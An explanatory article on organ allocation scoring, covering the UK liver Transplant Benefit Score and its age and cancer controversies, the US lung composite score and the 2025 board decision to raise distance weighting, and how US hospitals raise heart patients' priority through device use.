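MELD predicts how soon a patient will die without a transplant, but not how long they would live with one. The UK has used both predictions since March 2018, when its National Liver Offering Scheme began ranking most adults by a Transplant Benefit Score. It was apparently the first scheme anywhere to do this. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Offering Scheme Algorithms* describes the older system, in which an organ went to the transplant centre nearest the donor hospital and doctors there chose the patient.

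According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a working group began comparing possible rules in November 2013. It had to find the rule that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from registration. A year later it recommended ranking by benefit. NHS Blood and Transplant tests its schemes by simulating several versions and showing the results to clinicians, statisticians, managers and patients. The liver policy gives the group's conclusion but none of the simulated figures.

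### Two predictions for every liver

When a liver becomes available, the computer makes two predictions for each eligible patient. One is how long the patient would survive without a transplant, and the other is how long the patient would survive with this particular liver. Both cover only the next five years, or 1,826 days. The score is the difference between them:

score = ∫ S₁(t) dt − ∫ S₀(t) dt, from day 0 to day 1,826

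S₁(t) is the chance of being alive on day t with the transplant, and S₀(t) is the chance without it. Adding up each set of daily chances gives the number of days the patient can expect to live within the period.

The original score used 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to agediscrimination.info's *algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times*. The 2025 policy lists 16 about the patient and six about the donor. The patient facts include age, type of liver disease, the five blood measurements in MELD 3.0, kidney support, fluid in the abdomen and earlier abdominal surgery. For patients with liver cancer, the model also uses hepatitis C status, the number and size of tumours, and a tumour marker in the blood. It takes account of the donor's age, diabetes and cause of death, and of the blood group match, but it does not use waiting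 time.

Suppose two patients, Stella and Tom, could each receive either of the next two livers. Stella is sicker. The first liver comes from an elderly donor with diabetes. The second is better and would halve each patient's risk of death after surgery compared with the first.

| | Stella | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Expected days without a transplant | 200 | 500 |
| Expected days with the first liver | 1,100 | 1,550 |
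| Score for the first liver | 900 | 1,050 |
| Expected days with the second liver | 1,400 | 1,680 |
| Score for the second liver | 1,200 | 1,180 |

Ranking by urgency would put Stella first for both livers, while ranking by benefit would put Tom first for the first liver, because he would do much better with it. If both patients were still waiting when the second liver arrived, ranking by benefit would put Stella first, since she has more to gain from a good liver.

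### Patients outside the score

Super-urgent patients, who are in immediate danger, come before everyone on the scored list. Among super-urgent patients with a suitable blood group, whoever registered first gets the first offer. These patients are all about equally urgent, which is close to the case in which John and Millum defend a queue.

The next priority goes to children with hepatoblastoma, a liver cancer of early childhood, and adults with acute-on-chronic liver failure, a syndrome whose danger MELD underestimates. Both groups are also ranked by waiting time. Patients who need another organ along with the liver come after them. Children have priority for part of any liver that surgeons can split.

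A further group has "variant syndromes", conditions such as unbearable itching that can ruin a patient's life without greatly raising the predicted risk of death. For each liver that reaches the main adult list, a random draw by computer gives the scored patients a 90% chance of the offer and the variant group, who rank by waiting time, a 10% chance. The 10% reflects their share of registrations. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, published in October 2025, gives a median wait of 295 days for variant patients who received a liver this way in 2024/25, compared with 41 days for patients with chronic liver disease.

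The score applies only to livers from donors who died by brain-death criteria. When a donor is declared dead because the heart has stopped (circulatory death), the liver goes to a transplant centre, which chooses the patient. These livers carry about twice the risk of failure, but British surgeons are using more of them. As a result, the share of adult non-emergency transplants that came from offers to named patients fell from 61% in the scheme's first year to 43% in 2024/25. Even these figures include some patients ranked by waiting time.

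### What five years leaves out

The five-year limit also caps a patient's score. Someone who would probably live for 861 days without a transplant cannot score more than 965, even if the operation carried no risk and added forty years to their life. In every period the ninety-month review covers, at least three-quarters of the named offers it analyses for chronic liver disease went to patients who scored 965 or more.

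To see the effect of a longer period, suppose that patients like Zoe, who is 30, die at a steady rate of 25 per 100 patient-years while waiting and 2 per 100 after a transplant. For patients like Alan, who is 65, the rates are 80 and 6.

| Period counted | Zoe's gain from a transplant | Alan's gain from a transplant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.9 years | 3.1 years |
| 10 years | 5.4 years | 6.3 years |
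| 20 years | 12.5 years | 10.4 years |

Alan ranks first unless the period is longer than about thirteen and a half years, so doubling it to ten years would narrow the relative gap but not change the order.

Even with a longer horizon, who should go first still depends on how scarce livers are. If a second liver were certain to arrive in a year, the two-patient rule would put Alan first even with the twenty-year gains, because making him wait would lose 5.7 expected years and making Zoe wait would lose 2.8. If scarcity persists, only the size of the gains counts, so Zoe should go first.

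The UK lies between these cases. Of the adults who registered in 2022/23, 68% received a transplant within two years, 10% were still on the list, and 12% had died or become too ill for one. A later liver does come for most patients, which supports giving urgency considerable weight, but a substantial minority never get one.

### Deaths and offers since 2018

The ninety-month review follows adults from the date they registered. Its count of deaths includes patients who left the list because their condition had worsened, some of whom moved to the super-urgent list.

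| Year of registration | Died or too ill within a year | Transplanted within a year | Still on the list after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 to 2016/17 | 10–11% | 65–71% | 14–19% |
| 2018/19 | 6% | 74% | 16% |
| 2019/20 | 8% | 70% | 19% |
| 2020/21 | 12% | 61% | 20% |
| 2021/22 | 9% | 59% | 27% |
| 2022/23 | 9% | 60% | 25% |
| 2023/24 | 8% | 61% | 26% |

Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, report that waiting-list mortality fell in the scheme's first two years and that survival after transplant did not get worse. One-year mortality has mostly stayed below its earlier level, but two-year mortality fell from 12–14% before the scheme to 9% at first and has since ranged from 11% to 14%.

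It is hard to say how much of this is due to the score, because the scheme introduced national sharing at the same time. The proportion of adult brain-death livers that stayed in the donor's own zone fell from 74% to 22% in a year. Sharing alone could have saved lives by moving livers to sicker patients elsewhere. Later, the pandemic disrupted transplants and the supply of brain-death livers shrank. UK surgeons transplanted 765 of them in 2017/18 and 516 in 2024/25, so deaths could have risen even if the scheme was working as well as ever.

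Survival at ninety days and one year after transplant has not changed significantly. This is reassuring about safety, but it cannot confirm five-year predictions.

A high score does not guarantee a transplant. Centres declined 54% of the 9,915 offers to named patients. They accepted another 20% but did not use the liver for that patient, so 26% led to a transplant. The median number of named offers per patient was two, but 69 patients received at least eleven, and one received 34. If seven named patients turn a liver down because of the donor or the organ, all centres can bid for it and choose their own recipient.

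### The dispute over age

Nigel Heaton, a liver transplant surgeon, told the BBC that his younger patients were deteriorating while they waited and that some would die. TechInformed reports the BBC's figure that younger people were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. Before 2018, patients aged 26 to 39 waited about 40 days longer than those over 60. The same article also puts the later gap at more than 200 days. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, said that people under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were, according to the Financial Times, as cited in AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

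Attia, Rowe and colleagues criticised the score's opacity in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023), arguing that doctors and patients should be able to understand such an algorithm. The most detailed evidence comes from the same group's 2024 work, in which they used real and synthetic data to model scores for patients assessed at the Edinburgh transplant unit. Patients aged 60 or over had a median score of 1,317, compared with 706 for those aged 25 to 49, although standard severity scores such as MELD were the same in both groups.

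Almost the whole gap came from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger. Predicted survival after a transplant was nearly equal, at 1,599 and 1,573 days. Over five years, the benefit score therefore behaves much like an urgency score that gives age heavy weight. Many younger patients needed very severe disease to reach a score likely to bring an offer, while some older patients could reach it when they were too well to meet the usual criteria for joining the list. Trivedi described a real obstacle, but he overstated it by using the word "impossible".

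Older patients may well die sooner than younger ones with the same blood results. The researchers also report that after 2018, as more livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones, death rates became equal across ages, which suggests that older patients had previously been at greater risk. It is less certain that the difference is as large as threefold. If doctors used to transplant the sickest young patients quickly, the records would contain few young people who died waiting, and a model fitted to those records could underestimate the danger to similar patients. The researchers name biases in the waiting-list data and limited follow-up as possible sources of error.

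NHS Blood and Transplant defends the scheme on the basis of its aims. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists more years of life from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list as expected results, but not equal waits. Allen and colleagues conclude that the scheme met its objectives, and add that it is still being monitored for signs that it disadvantages some patients. Like a learned triage model, an allocation rule can treat groups equally on one measure, such as deaths, and unequally on another, such as waits.

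The transplant figures complicate the complaint about age. The table shows the ages of adult non-emergency recipients, calculated from the counts in the ninety-month review.

| Livers and recipients | 2017/18 | 2018/19 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-death livers: under 50 | 35% | 29% | 30% |
| Brain-death livers: 60 and over | 33% | 39% | 41% |
| Circulatory-death livers: under 50 | 20% | 25% | 31% |
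| Circulatory-death livers: 60 and over | 39% | 35% | 34% |
| All livers: under 50 | 31% | 28% | 30% |
| All livers: 60 and over | 34% | 38% | 38% |

Patients under 50 received fewer of the livers allocated by score but more of those that centres allocate themselves. Their overall share has nearly recovered, but they now depend more on the riskier type of liver and on their own centre's decision to favour them.

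### Liver cancer and the 2022 re-estimation

American rules add points to the MELD scores of patients with liver cancer because the blood tests can miss the danger they face. The British scheme instead uses a separate prediction model for these patients, and that model gave strange results for some of them.

Among cancer patients with the mildest liver failure who received named offers, the median score fell from 297 days in 2019/20 to 70 the next year and 9 the year after, according to NHS Blood and Transplant. A score of 9 means the model predicted that a transplant would add nine days of life over five years. One possible reason for the low scores is that patients leave the list when their tumours grow too large, so those who remain in the records appear to be at lower risk than they were when they joined.

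In the year before the scheme, cancer patients received 17% of adult non-emergency livers donated after brain death. In 2021/22 they received 9%. Here too, centres offset much of the fall. In the scheme's first year they gave cancer patients half of their livers donated after circulatory death, up from 30%.

On 4 October 2022 NHS Blood and Transplant re-estimated the weights in the score and the survival curves behind it. In the three periods since then, the median score for cancer patients with the mildest liver failure has been between 758 and 858, based on only 20 offers. By 2024/25 cancer patients were receiving 12% of livers donated after brain death. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response, seven patient groups ask whether an adjustment made to correct an unintended consequence for cancer patients has worked, presumably referring to the 2022 change.

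In May 2023, after discussion in the monitoring committee, NHS Blood and Transplant corrected the re-estimated score so that it no longer counted whether patients without cancer were in hospital. The ninety-month review gives no reason for the change. One possible reason is that doctors decide whom to admit and could use admission to raise a patient's priority, as American hospitals once did by moving patients into intensive care.

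### What the public can check

*Organ Offering Scheme Algorithms* is the scheme's public transparency record. It was published on the government's website in June 2025 and covers all the organ schemes. According to the record, software ranks the patients, clinicians make the final decision, and patients can challenge the information used about them. The risks it lists include "significant adverse effects for some patients", which NHS Blood and Transplant tries to reduce by involving patients and clinicians in design and review.

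The record does not list the factors in the liver score. It refers readers to the allocation policy, which lists them without their weights, so a patient could not recalculate a score from the two documents. The record also dates the liver model to March 2018 and omits the 2022 re-estimation. The policy's list is misleading too, because it still includes hospital admission without noting that this no longer counts for most patients.

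The scheme has been under formal review since at least March 2025, when British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to comment. The groups behind PSC Support's response asked for independent peer review of the calculation, reconsideration of how it weighs age, and more emphasis on years of life beyond the first five, now that more data exist. A longer horizon would have to rely on older data, because ten-year survival can only be measured in patients who had their transplants at least ten years ago, when surgery and donors were different.

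The groups also want quality of life to count. One patient, who received a transplant at 27, had made a plan to end their life after a couple of years on the list. Even a perfectly accurate score does not measure that kind of suffering if it is based only on survival.

The policy that took effect in October 2025 changed how many livers a centre can accept at once and which livers surgeons should split, but not the score. According to *Summary from SCR*, NHS Blood and Transplant's statisticians were still helping at that stage to evaluate and carry out any changes the review required.

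## Lungs: combining urgency, survival and distance in one score

The British liver score ranks patients by expected benefit alone. American lung allocation has combined urgency with survival after transplant since 2005, and in March 2023 OPTN added distance, blood type and several other attributes to the score. Waiting time, which once largely determined patients' order, now adds no points.

### From a queue to a score

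Until 2005, a donated lung generally went to the compatible patient in the local area who had waited longest. Doctors responded by listing patients early in their disease to build up waiting time, according to slides published by the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance (2024). This favored people with slowly progressing conditions such as emphysema over people with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that often kills within a few years and can worsen suddenly.

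In 1995 OPTN adjusted for the urgency of patients with that diagnosis by giving them 90 extra days of waiting time, the only unit the system had. The adjustment was small, moving a patient ahead of only those who had joined the list up to three months earlier. According to the slides, nobody ever studied its effect.

The federal rule required OPTN to rely less on waiting time, and a committee began work on lung allocation in 1999. The Lung Allocation Score took effect in May 2005. It used two predictions: W, the number of days a patient could expect to live over the next year without a transplant, and P, the number of days the patient could expect to live in the first year after one.

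raw score = P − 2W

Lung Allocation Score = 100 × (raw score + 730) / 1,095

The second line only converts the result to a scale from 0 to 100. P − W is the transplant benefit, and the raw score subtracts W from it a second time, which gives urgency extra weight. Suppose Leah can expect to live 50 days without a transplant and 200 with one, while Paul can expect 120 and 320. Paul would gain 200 days and Leah 150, so a rule based only on benefit would put Paul first. But Leah's raw score is 100 and Paul's is 80, which convert to 75.8 and 74.0, so Leah gets the lungs. For adults, waiting time was now used only to break ties.

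Candidates were still ranked by location before score. *Changes in Lung Allocation* (Lease, 2021) describes how local candidates were offered lungs first until 24 November 2017, when an emergency change replaced the local area with a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor hospital. Candidates within 500, 1,000 and 1,500 miles came next, in that order. An adult with a score of 90 who was 251 miles away could therefore rank behind one with a score of 35 who was 249 miles away. OPTN's *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* proposed a composite score mainly to remove these hard boundaries.

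### The weights of March 2023

The table shows the composite score's original weights and those that replaced them in May 2026, as listed in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025).

| Attribute | What earns points | March 2023 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | Short expected survival over the next year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Post-transplant survival | Long expected survival over the five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
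| Candidate biology | Blood type, antibodies or height that rule out many donors (a third of the points each) | 15 | 14.17 |
| Patient access | Being under 18 when listed (four-fifths of the points) or having donated an organ while alive (one-fifth) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Placement efficiency | A short distance between donor and transplant hospital | 10 | 15 |

Children, whose access to adult lungs had been publicly disputed in 2013, received 20 extra points. An adult who had never donated an organ could not earn any of the 25 points for patient access, so most candidates could score at most 75. Urgency and post-transplant survival each made up a third of those 75 points, and distance made up 13%.

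Equal weights for urgency and survival look like a retreat from the old formula, which counted each expected day on the list twice. The scales complicate that reading. Survival points rise in a straight line, with one point for every 73 days. Urgency points follow a curve:

urgency points = 25 × (25^(1 − W/365) − 1) / 24

A candidate who can expect to live 330 of the next 365 days without a transplant gets 0.4 points, and one who can expect to live 300 days gets 0.8. A candidate with 90 expected days gets 10.7 points, and one with 60 gets 14.3. Losing 30 expected days therefore adds less than half a point for a fairly stable patient and 3.6 points for a critically ill one. A candidate would need about 260 more days of expected survival after surgery to gain the same 3.6 points.

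A candidate whose condition doesn't change gains no points by waiting, so someone like Ruth, stable for three years, would have the same urgency points as on the day she joined. Waiting time breaks ties, but exact ties are rare because OPTN calculates the score to several decimal places.

### Choosing weights by comparing attributes in pairs

OPTN asked the public and transplant professionals to help the lung committee by taking part in an exercise, according to its *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Organs Project*. The exercise used the analytic hierarchy process, which turns many small judgements into a set of weights. Participants compare two attributes at a time and state which matters more and by how much, usually on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9.

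Suppose one participant considers urgency twice as important as post-transplant survival, survival three times as important as distance, and urgency four times as important as distance. These answers are slightly inconsistent, because the first two imply that urgency is six times as important as distance. To find a compromise, the method takes each attribute's importance relative to itself and to the other two, multiplies these three ratios, and takes the cube root. Urgency gets the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is 2.00. Survival gets 1.14 and distance 0.44. Dividing by the total gives weights of 56%, 32% and 12%. The same approach works with more attributes, though the arithmetic is longer, and a separate index measures how inconsistent a participant's answers are.

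Decision theorists have long criticised the method. One complaint is that participants give their opinions in words, which don't determine the numbers used to calculate the weights. Two attributes get 75% and 25% if "moderately more important" means 3, but 67% and 33% if it means 2. Another complaint is that adding a new option can reverse the order of two existing ones when analysts compare the options, as well as the attributes, in pairs. The lung score avoids this problem because it measures every candidate on fixed scales, so Leah's points do not change when Paul joins the list.

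A more serious problem is that participants judge how important each factor is without a range of values for it. Whether urgency matters more than distance depends on whether the distances are 50 and 100 miles or 50 and 3,000. A 10% weight for distance has no definite meaning until someone also decides how quickly the points fall with each mile, and the pairwise answers do not include that decision. Averages can also mislead. If half the participants care almost only about urgency and half almost only about survival, the average is an even split between the two that hardly anyone wanted.

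Any weighted sum also scores each attribute separately. Suppose a candidate's height rules out half of all donors and her antibodies rule out half of the rest. She can use a quarter of donated lungs, and under the 2023 formulas she gets 0.45 points for each obstacle, or 0.9 in total. A candidate whose antibodies alone rule out three-quarters of donors has the same chance of finding a suitable donor but gets 1.5 points. A representative of the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses US transplant data, similarly told the lung committee in November 2025 that the disadvantages of height and blood type multiply. The committee's minutes, published by OPTN (2025), also record that short candidates already had lower transplant rates and that this mostly affects women.

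### Blood type O and the first results

The committee had to correct the score within seven months. Lungs from a donor with blood type O can go to patients of any blood type, but type O patients can accept only type O lungs. The earlier rules had protected type O patients by putting candidates with the donor's blood type first. The composite score replaced that priority with points, and transplants among type O candidates fell. Neeraj Sinha, who works for an OPTN member institution and wrote in a personal capacity, explained in a comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* that the simulations had given too little weight to the loss of the old priority.

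The correction took effect on 27 September 2023. It gave type O candidates the full 5 points for blood type, type B candidates 2.24, type A 0.30 and type AB none. Only the point scale changed, and the weight on blood type stayed at 5%.

In October 2025 the committee compared the two years after the correction with the two years before the composite score took effect in March 2023. According to minutes published by OPTN (2025), waiting-list mortality fell significantly among candidates with blood types O and B. Transplant rates rose and median times to transplant fell for every blood type, but type O candidates gained least and fell further behind the others. More type O lungs were going to patients with other blood types than under the old rules, and some of those recipients were not very urgent.

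A February 2026 review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, also reports more transplants and lower waiting-list mortality in early national and multicentre analyses. These analyses mostly compare results over time, and hospitals were changing other things too. A commenter on OPTN's proposal mentions advances in technology and growing use of donors declared dead by circulatory criteria. The score probably contributed to the fall in deaths, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

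Lungs are less scarce than kidneys. Between 80% and 95% of lung candidates received a transplant, depending on blood type and period. In the two-patient model, urgency should count most when the patient who waits will probably get a later organ, which is usually the case for lungs.

### The board overrules its lung committee

By then the committee was planning to help type O candidates further. Its simulations suggested that a larger weight on blood type would narrow the gap without raising total deaths. On 16 October 2025 the OPTN board told the committee to deal with distance first, because HRSA had found that out-of-sequence allocation had risen since the composite score began.

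The composite score let the sickest candidates receive lungs from donors in a wider area, so organ procurement organizations often had to deal with many distant hospitals. The median number of transplant programmes among the first 25 candidates on a match run rose from about 8 to 15, according to the 30 October minutes from OPTN (2025). HRSA's representatives argued that this made the official order harder to follow, and that organizations might be turning to programmes they expected to accept the lungs. If so, points for urgency were losing some of their effect, because a high rank does not help a patient whom the organization skips.

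At the same meeting, the committee saw a first set of simulations. Giving distance more weight would shorten journeys, but it would probably increase deaths on the waiting list and widen the gap for patients with blood type O. The committee resolved to oppose any change expected to raise waiting-list mortality. It asked instead for closer monitoring of the organizations that skipped patients most often and for faster introduction of efficiency measures already approved.

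HRSA continued with its plan. According to minutes of 13 November (OPTN, 2025), its representative said that the aim was to comply with the National Organ Transplant Act and that the composite score would allow quick adjustments later. When a committee member asked whether the simulations could show that compliance would improve, an attendee replied that they could not, because non-compliance depends on unpredictable human behaviour.

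Four days later the committee looked at three new distance scales. The one that did least harm to children, with a weight of 15%, cut the median journey by about 100 nautical miles and the number of programmes among the first 25 candidates from 16 to 14. Simulated deaths rose slightly, possibly by chance. All twelve members who voted wanted to monitor the trend, which was already improving, before making any change. The vice chair then asked which option they would choose if the board insisted on a change. Nine picked the 15% scale and three abstained.

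On 20 November, the board voted 30 to 2 to adopt the fallback as an emergency action that would expire after twelve months unless the board made it permanent, amended it or replaced it following public comment. According to the minutes from OPTN (2025), Matthew Hartwig, the committee's chair, told the board that out-of-sequence allocation of lungs had fallen almost to its level before the composite score. Board members discussed whether the improvement would last once organizations no longer felt watched, and the consequences for other organs, whose composite scores were on hold.

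### How far the new rules favour nearby patients

Two hypothetical candidates, U and V, illustrate the effect of the new weights. They are equal except that U earns 60% of the available urgency points and 20% of the distance points, while V earns 45% and 55%, respectively.

| | U | V |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency points, old weights | 15.0 | 11.25 |
| Distance points, old weights | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| Total, old weights | 17.0 | 16.75 |
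| Urgency points, new weights | 14.2 | 10.6 |
| Distance points, new weights | 3.0 | 8.25 |
| Total, new weights | 17.2 | 18.9 |

U is sicker and used to come first by a quarter of a point. V now leads by 1.7.

This example holds the percentages fixed, but the distance scale also changed. The old formulas reduced points slowly with distance, so a candidate 1,000 nautical miles from the donor still got 72% of the maximum. The new one keeps 85% of the points for anyone within 400 miles and then drops steeply.

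| Distance from donor hospital (nautical miles) | Old points, out of 10 | New points, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.8 | 14.7 |
| 200 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| 400 | 8.4 | 12.8 |
| 700 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 3.8 |
| 2,000 | 3.8 | 2.9 |

Being 200 miles away instead of 1,000 used to be worth 1.5 points and is now worth 9.2, six times as much. The larger weight multiplied the difference by 1.5, and the new scale multiplied it by four. Suppose U is 1,000 miles from the donor and V is 200, with the same urgency as before. Under the old rules, U led 22.2 to 20.0. With the new weights and the old scale, U would still have led 24.9 to 23.7. With both changes, V leads U 23.6 to 17.9.

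A candidate 200 miles from the donor might expect to live 180 of the next 365 days without a transplant. Before the change, an otherwise identical candidate 1,000 miles away would have had the same score if she could expect to live about 151 of those days. Now she would have the same score only if she could expect to live about 62.

Public descriptions of the change mostly mention the increase from 10% to 15%, but the steeper distance scale is the larger part. A week before the vote, the vice chair of the lung committee worried that this scale would bring back something like the old circles. He noted that the blood type correction had a large effect through a change of scale alone.

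### Objections and public comment

The emergency change took more than five months to start. In February 2026, OPTN's executive committee was still coordinating the work with HRSA, according to its minutes (OPTN, 2026). Patients had not heard when their scores would change. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), supported by 17 other patient groups, wrote to ask for a date, a public comment period and an explanation of why the board had set aside its experts. The new rules took effect on 7 May. Public comment opened on 20 May, according to the board's minutes (OPTN, 2026), and closed on 3 July.

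Nearly all the published comments that discuss the change oppose it or question how the board made it. Many repeat a template, and the Lung Transplant Foundation reported before the deadline that nearly 350 people had used its online form, so the number of comments is a poor measure of how many separate arguments there are. Some individual comments are more useful. Two directors of the lung programme at Tampa General Hospital argued that the change would hurt older patients with fibrosis, who already lose points for their predicted survival after transplant and would now also lose points for distant donors. Vikram Pattanayak, who directs a tissue-matching laboratory, pointed out that nobody had modelled the effect on patients with many antibodies, who may need to search the whole country for a donor they can accept.

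LifeLink of Florida, an organ procurement organization, supported the goal of reducing out-of-sequence allocation. Its comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* asked the board to explain why it had departed from the committee's advice. Darren Lahrman, who signed the comment as executive director, is a member of the board. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (2026) "strongly" opposed both the policy and the process.

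Sinha also argues in his comment that lung allocation has rewarded extreme illness since 2005, so doctors refer patients later and patients become too frail to do well. He thinks equal weights for urgency and survival did not stop this, partly because the score applies only to patients who have already been referred. He would reduce a candidate's priority once illness passes the point at which a transplant does most good. If the board kept the extra points for distance, he would take them from the points given to children, who would then get 15 instead of 20 and still outrank adults. Sinha admits that the harm from late transplants is hard to prove, and his comment gives no measurements of it. But his concern fits the theory, because a rule that adds urgency points without limit relies on the survival prediction to identify patients whom surgery can no longer help much.

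For the option the board adopted, the simulated increase in waiting-list mortality was within the margin of error, so the patient groups' letter goes too far in stating that the modelling showed a negative effect. Their complaint about timing is better founded. The problem was shrinking before the vote, the committee had asked for only three to six more months of data, and the change then took almost six months to introduce. The board could have waited for most of that data without delaying the change.

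It will be hard to tell whether the new rules cause more deaths. HRSA's representative told the committee that results would be visible in the data in about two months. If 1,000 people are waiting and 15 die per 100 patient-years, about 25 would die in that time. An attendee told the committee that a substantial rise in the weight on distance would add two deaths per 100 patient-years, or about three in two months. Chance alone could easily move the total from 25 to 20 or 30. OPTN plans to compare five periods, one of which begins in August 2025, when out-of-sequence allocation started to get more attention. That should help to separate the effect of the new rules from the improvement that came before them.

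At a board meeting in June 2026, one member asked for public data on out-of-sequence allocation by organ, partly to judge the lung change, according to minutes from OPTN (2026). HRSA was still working on the data. Another member asked why no new comments had appeared online since 22 May, and staff found that a faulty web page had hidden them. Under the November vote, the change lapses in May 2027 unless the board acts first.

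When the board voted, only lungs were allocated by a composite score. Kidneys, pancreases, livers and hearts still had priority tiers, and HRSA's halt on new composite scores remained in place. The board's resolution nevertheless applied a 15% weight for placement efficiency to every active policy with that attribute.

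## How hospitals raise their patients' priority, and what limits it

In US heart allocation, an adult's priority tier depends largely on the treatment that keeps them alive, so doctors can influence how high their patients rank. Hospitals once influenced liver patients' priority in a similar way, and they can also manipulate waiting time.

### Six tiers and the devices that set them

In October 2018 OPTN replaced its three tiers for adults with six, called statuses, because the old top tier included patients with very different risks of death. The table shows the main ways to qualify under the 2018 text of OPTN's *Policy 6*.

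| Status | Main ways for an adult to qualify | First period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ECMO, a machine that pumps and oxygenates blood outside the body; certain surgically implanted pumps for both sides of the heart | 7 days for ECMO, 14 for the pumps |
| 2 | A balloon pump, or another temporary pump threaded in through a blood vessel; an artificial heart; a failing implanted pump | 14 days |
| 3 | High doses or combinations of heart-strengthening drugs, with close monitoring; some complications of an implanted pump | 14 days for the drugs |
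| 4 | An implanted pump without complications; certain congenital and heart-muscle diseases | Usually 90 days |
| 5 | Waiting for another organ at the same hospital | 180 days |
| 6 | Any other adult suitable for a transplant | 180 days |

Among patients at the same status, waiting time largely decides the order, but only time spent at that status or a more urgent one counts. Ruth, whose implanted pump keeps her stable, is in status 4. If a complication moved her up to status 3, her three years of waiting would stop counting and she would join the back of that group.

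Owen is in status 3 if his doctors support him with drugs, and in status 2 if they insert a balloon pump, a catheter in the main artery that inflates and deflates to help the heart. The 2018 text required almost the same readings for both (low blood pressure, weak output from the heart and high pressure behind it), so for many patients the treatment alone decided their status.

Patients in higher tiers receive transplants much sooner. *Changes to Adult Heart Allocation Improve Candidate Stratification* reports median times to transplant of 5 days in status 1, 10 in status 2 and 28 in status 3. Transplants were about six times as frequent in status 2 as in status 3.

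### More pumps and a crowded second tier

Commenters warned OPTN in 2016 that hospitals would use balloon pumps to raise patients' priority because the pumps are easy to insert, according to *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements*, a briefing for OPTN's board (Carmack, 2023). The heart committee tightened the criteria but kept the pump in status 2, since patients with one were then dying at about the same rate as others in that tier.

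The proportion of transplant recipients who had been on a balloon pump then rose from 7.0% to 24.9%, according to a 2020 study by Huckaby and colleagues cited in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026). *Survival trends in heart transplant patients supported on ECMO and IABP* reports that the proportion supported by ECMO also rose, from 1.4% in the earlier period to 5.8% in the later one.

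These devices carry risks. A balloon pump can cause bleeding, especially if it stays in for a long time, and can reduce blood flow to the abdominal organs. It can also confine patients to bed, although *Bridging Over Troubled Waters*, a review of the 2018 change, notes that they can walk if surgeons insert it near the shoulder.

Hospitals later moved to the Impella, a small motor-driven pump that doctors thread into the heart. In 2024, the Impella alone supported 974 adult recipients and the balloon pump alone supported 716, according to Colvin, Smith and colleagues' *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*. Transplants in patients with only a left ventricular assist device (LVAD), the kind of implanted pump that Ruth has, fell from 1,288 in 2016 to 600 in 2024. A change in how OPTN records Impellas may explain part of that fall.

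The share of adult candidates in status 2 rose from 20% in 2019 to 31% in 2024, and the tier's transplant rate fell by 14%. As a tier fills up, a place in it gives a patient less advantage, so hospitals have more reason to aim for the tier above. The share of candidates in status 1 rose from 4.2% to 9.3% over the same period. Waiting time also decides more cases when more patients share a tier. Heavy use of devices therefore makes a system meant to rank by urgency work more like a first-come queue, at least among patients with similar devices.

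### Manipulation or correction?

Anagnostides and colleagues call this kind of manipulation "rampant". They add that a clinician might reply that the tiers are crude and that a doctor who upgrades a patient may be correcting a mistake the rules cannot detect.

The tiers are a crude measure of urgency. In 2024, candidates in status 5 died at a rate of 16.5 per 100 patient-years, compared with 10.6 in status 3 and 4.1 in status 4, even though both rank above status 5. *Evaluation of the OPTN Six-Status Heart Allocation System* reports that a model combining the statuses with six patient characteristics correctly predicted more than 80% of deaths within six months on the waiting list. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the figure does not include how many survivors the model also predicted would die.

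*Impact of the new heart allocation policy on patients* reports that most patients with restrictive, hypertrophic or congenital heart disease joined the list in status 4 but tended to be in the more urgent status 2 by the time of transplant, apparently because of balloon pumps. Critics had objected that the treatments used to set the tiers generally do not help such patients. Doctors therefore probably inserted many of the pumps to raise the patients' priority, but they may have been right that the patients deserved it.

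Gradual medical progress cannot be the main cause of the rise, because it came suddenly after 2018. But the timing doesn't show whether the cause was manipulation or correction, since doctors would respond to the new rules in either case. Death rates are hard to interpret too. Carmack cites a 2023 study of 3,638 candidates in status 2, in which those with balloon pumps died at a rate closer to that of status 3. The heart committee concluded that these candidates were less urgent. Some clinicians replied that the death rate was low because the pump works well.

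*Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* has the same difficulty. Among high-urgency patients not on ECMO, deaths on the list fell from 19% to 7% after the change, while the share with balloon pumps rose from 12% to 42%. Faster transplants may have saved lives, but hospitals may also have moved patients who were less sick into the high-urgency group.

OPTN examined 2,206 status 2 registrations that relied on a balloon pump. Earlier status forms showed that 17% of the patients had first received drugs at the doses required for status 3, while another set of records showed 35%. Many hospitals seem to have used the pump without first trying drugs at those doses. But the rules did not require them to try drugs first at the time, and the gap between the two figures suggests that the records were incomplete.

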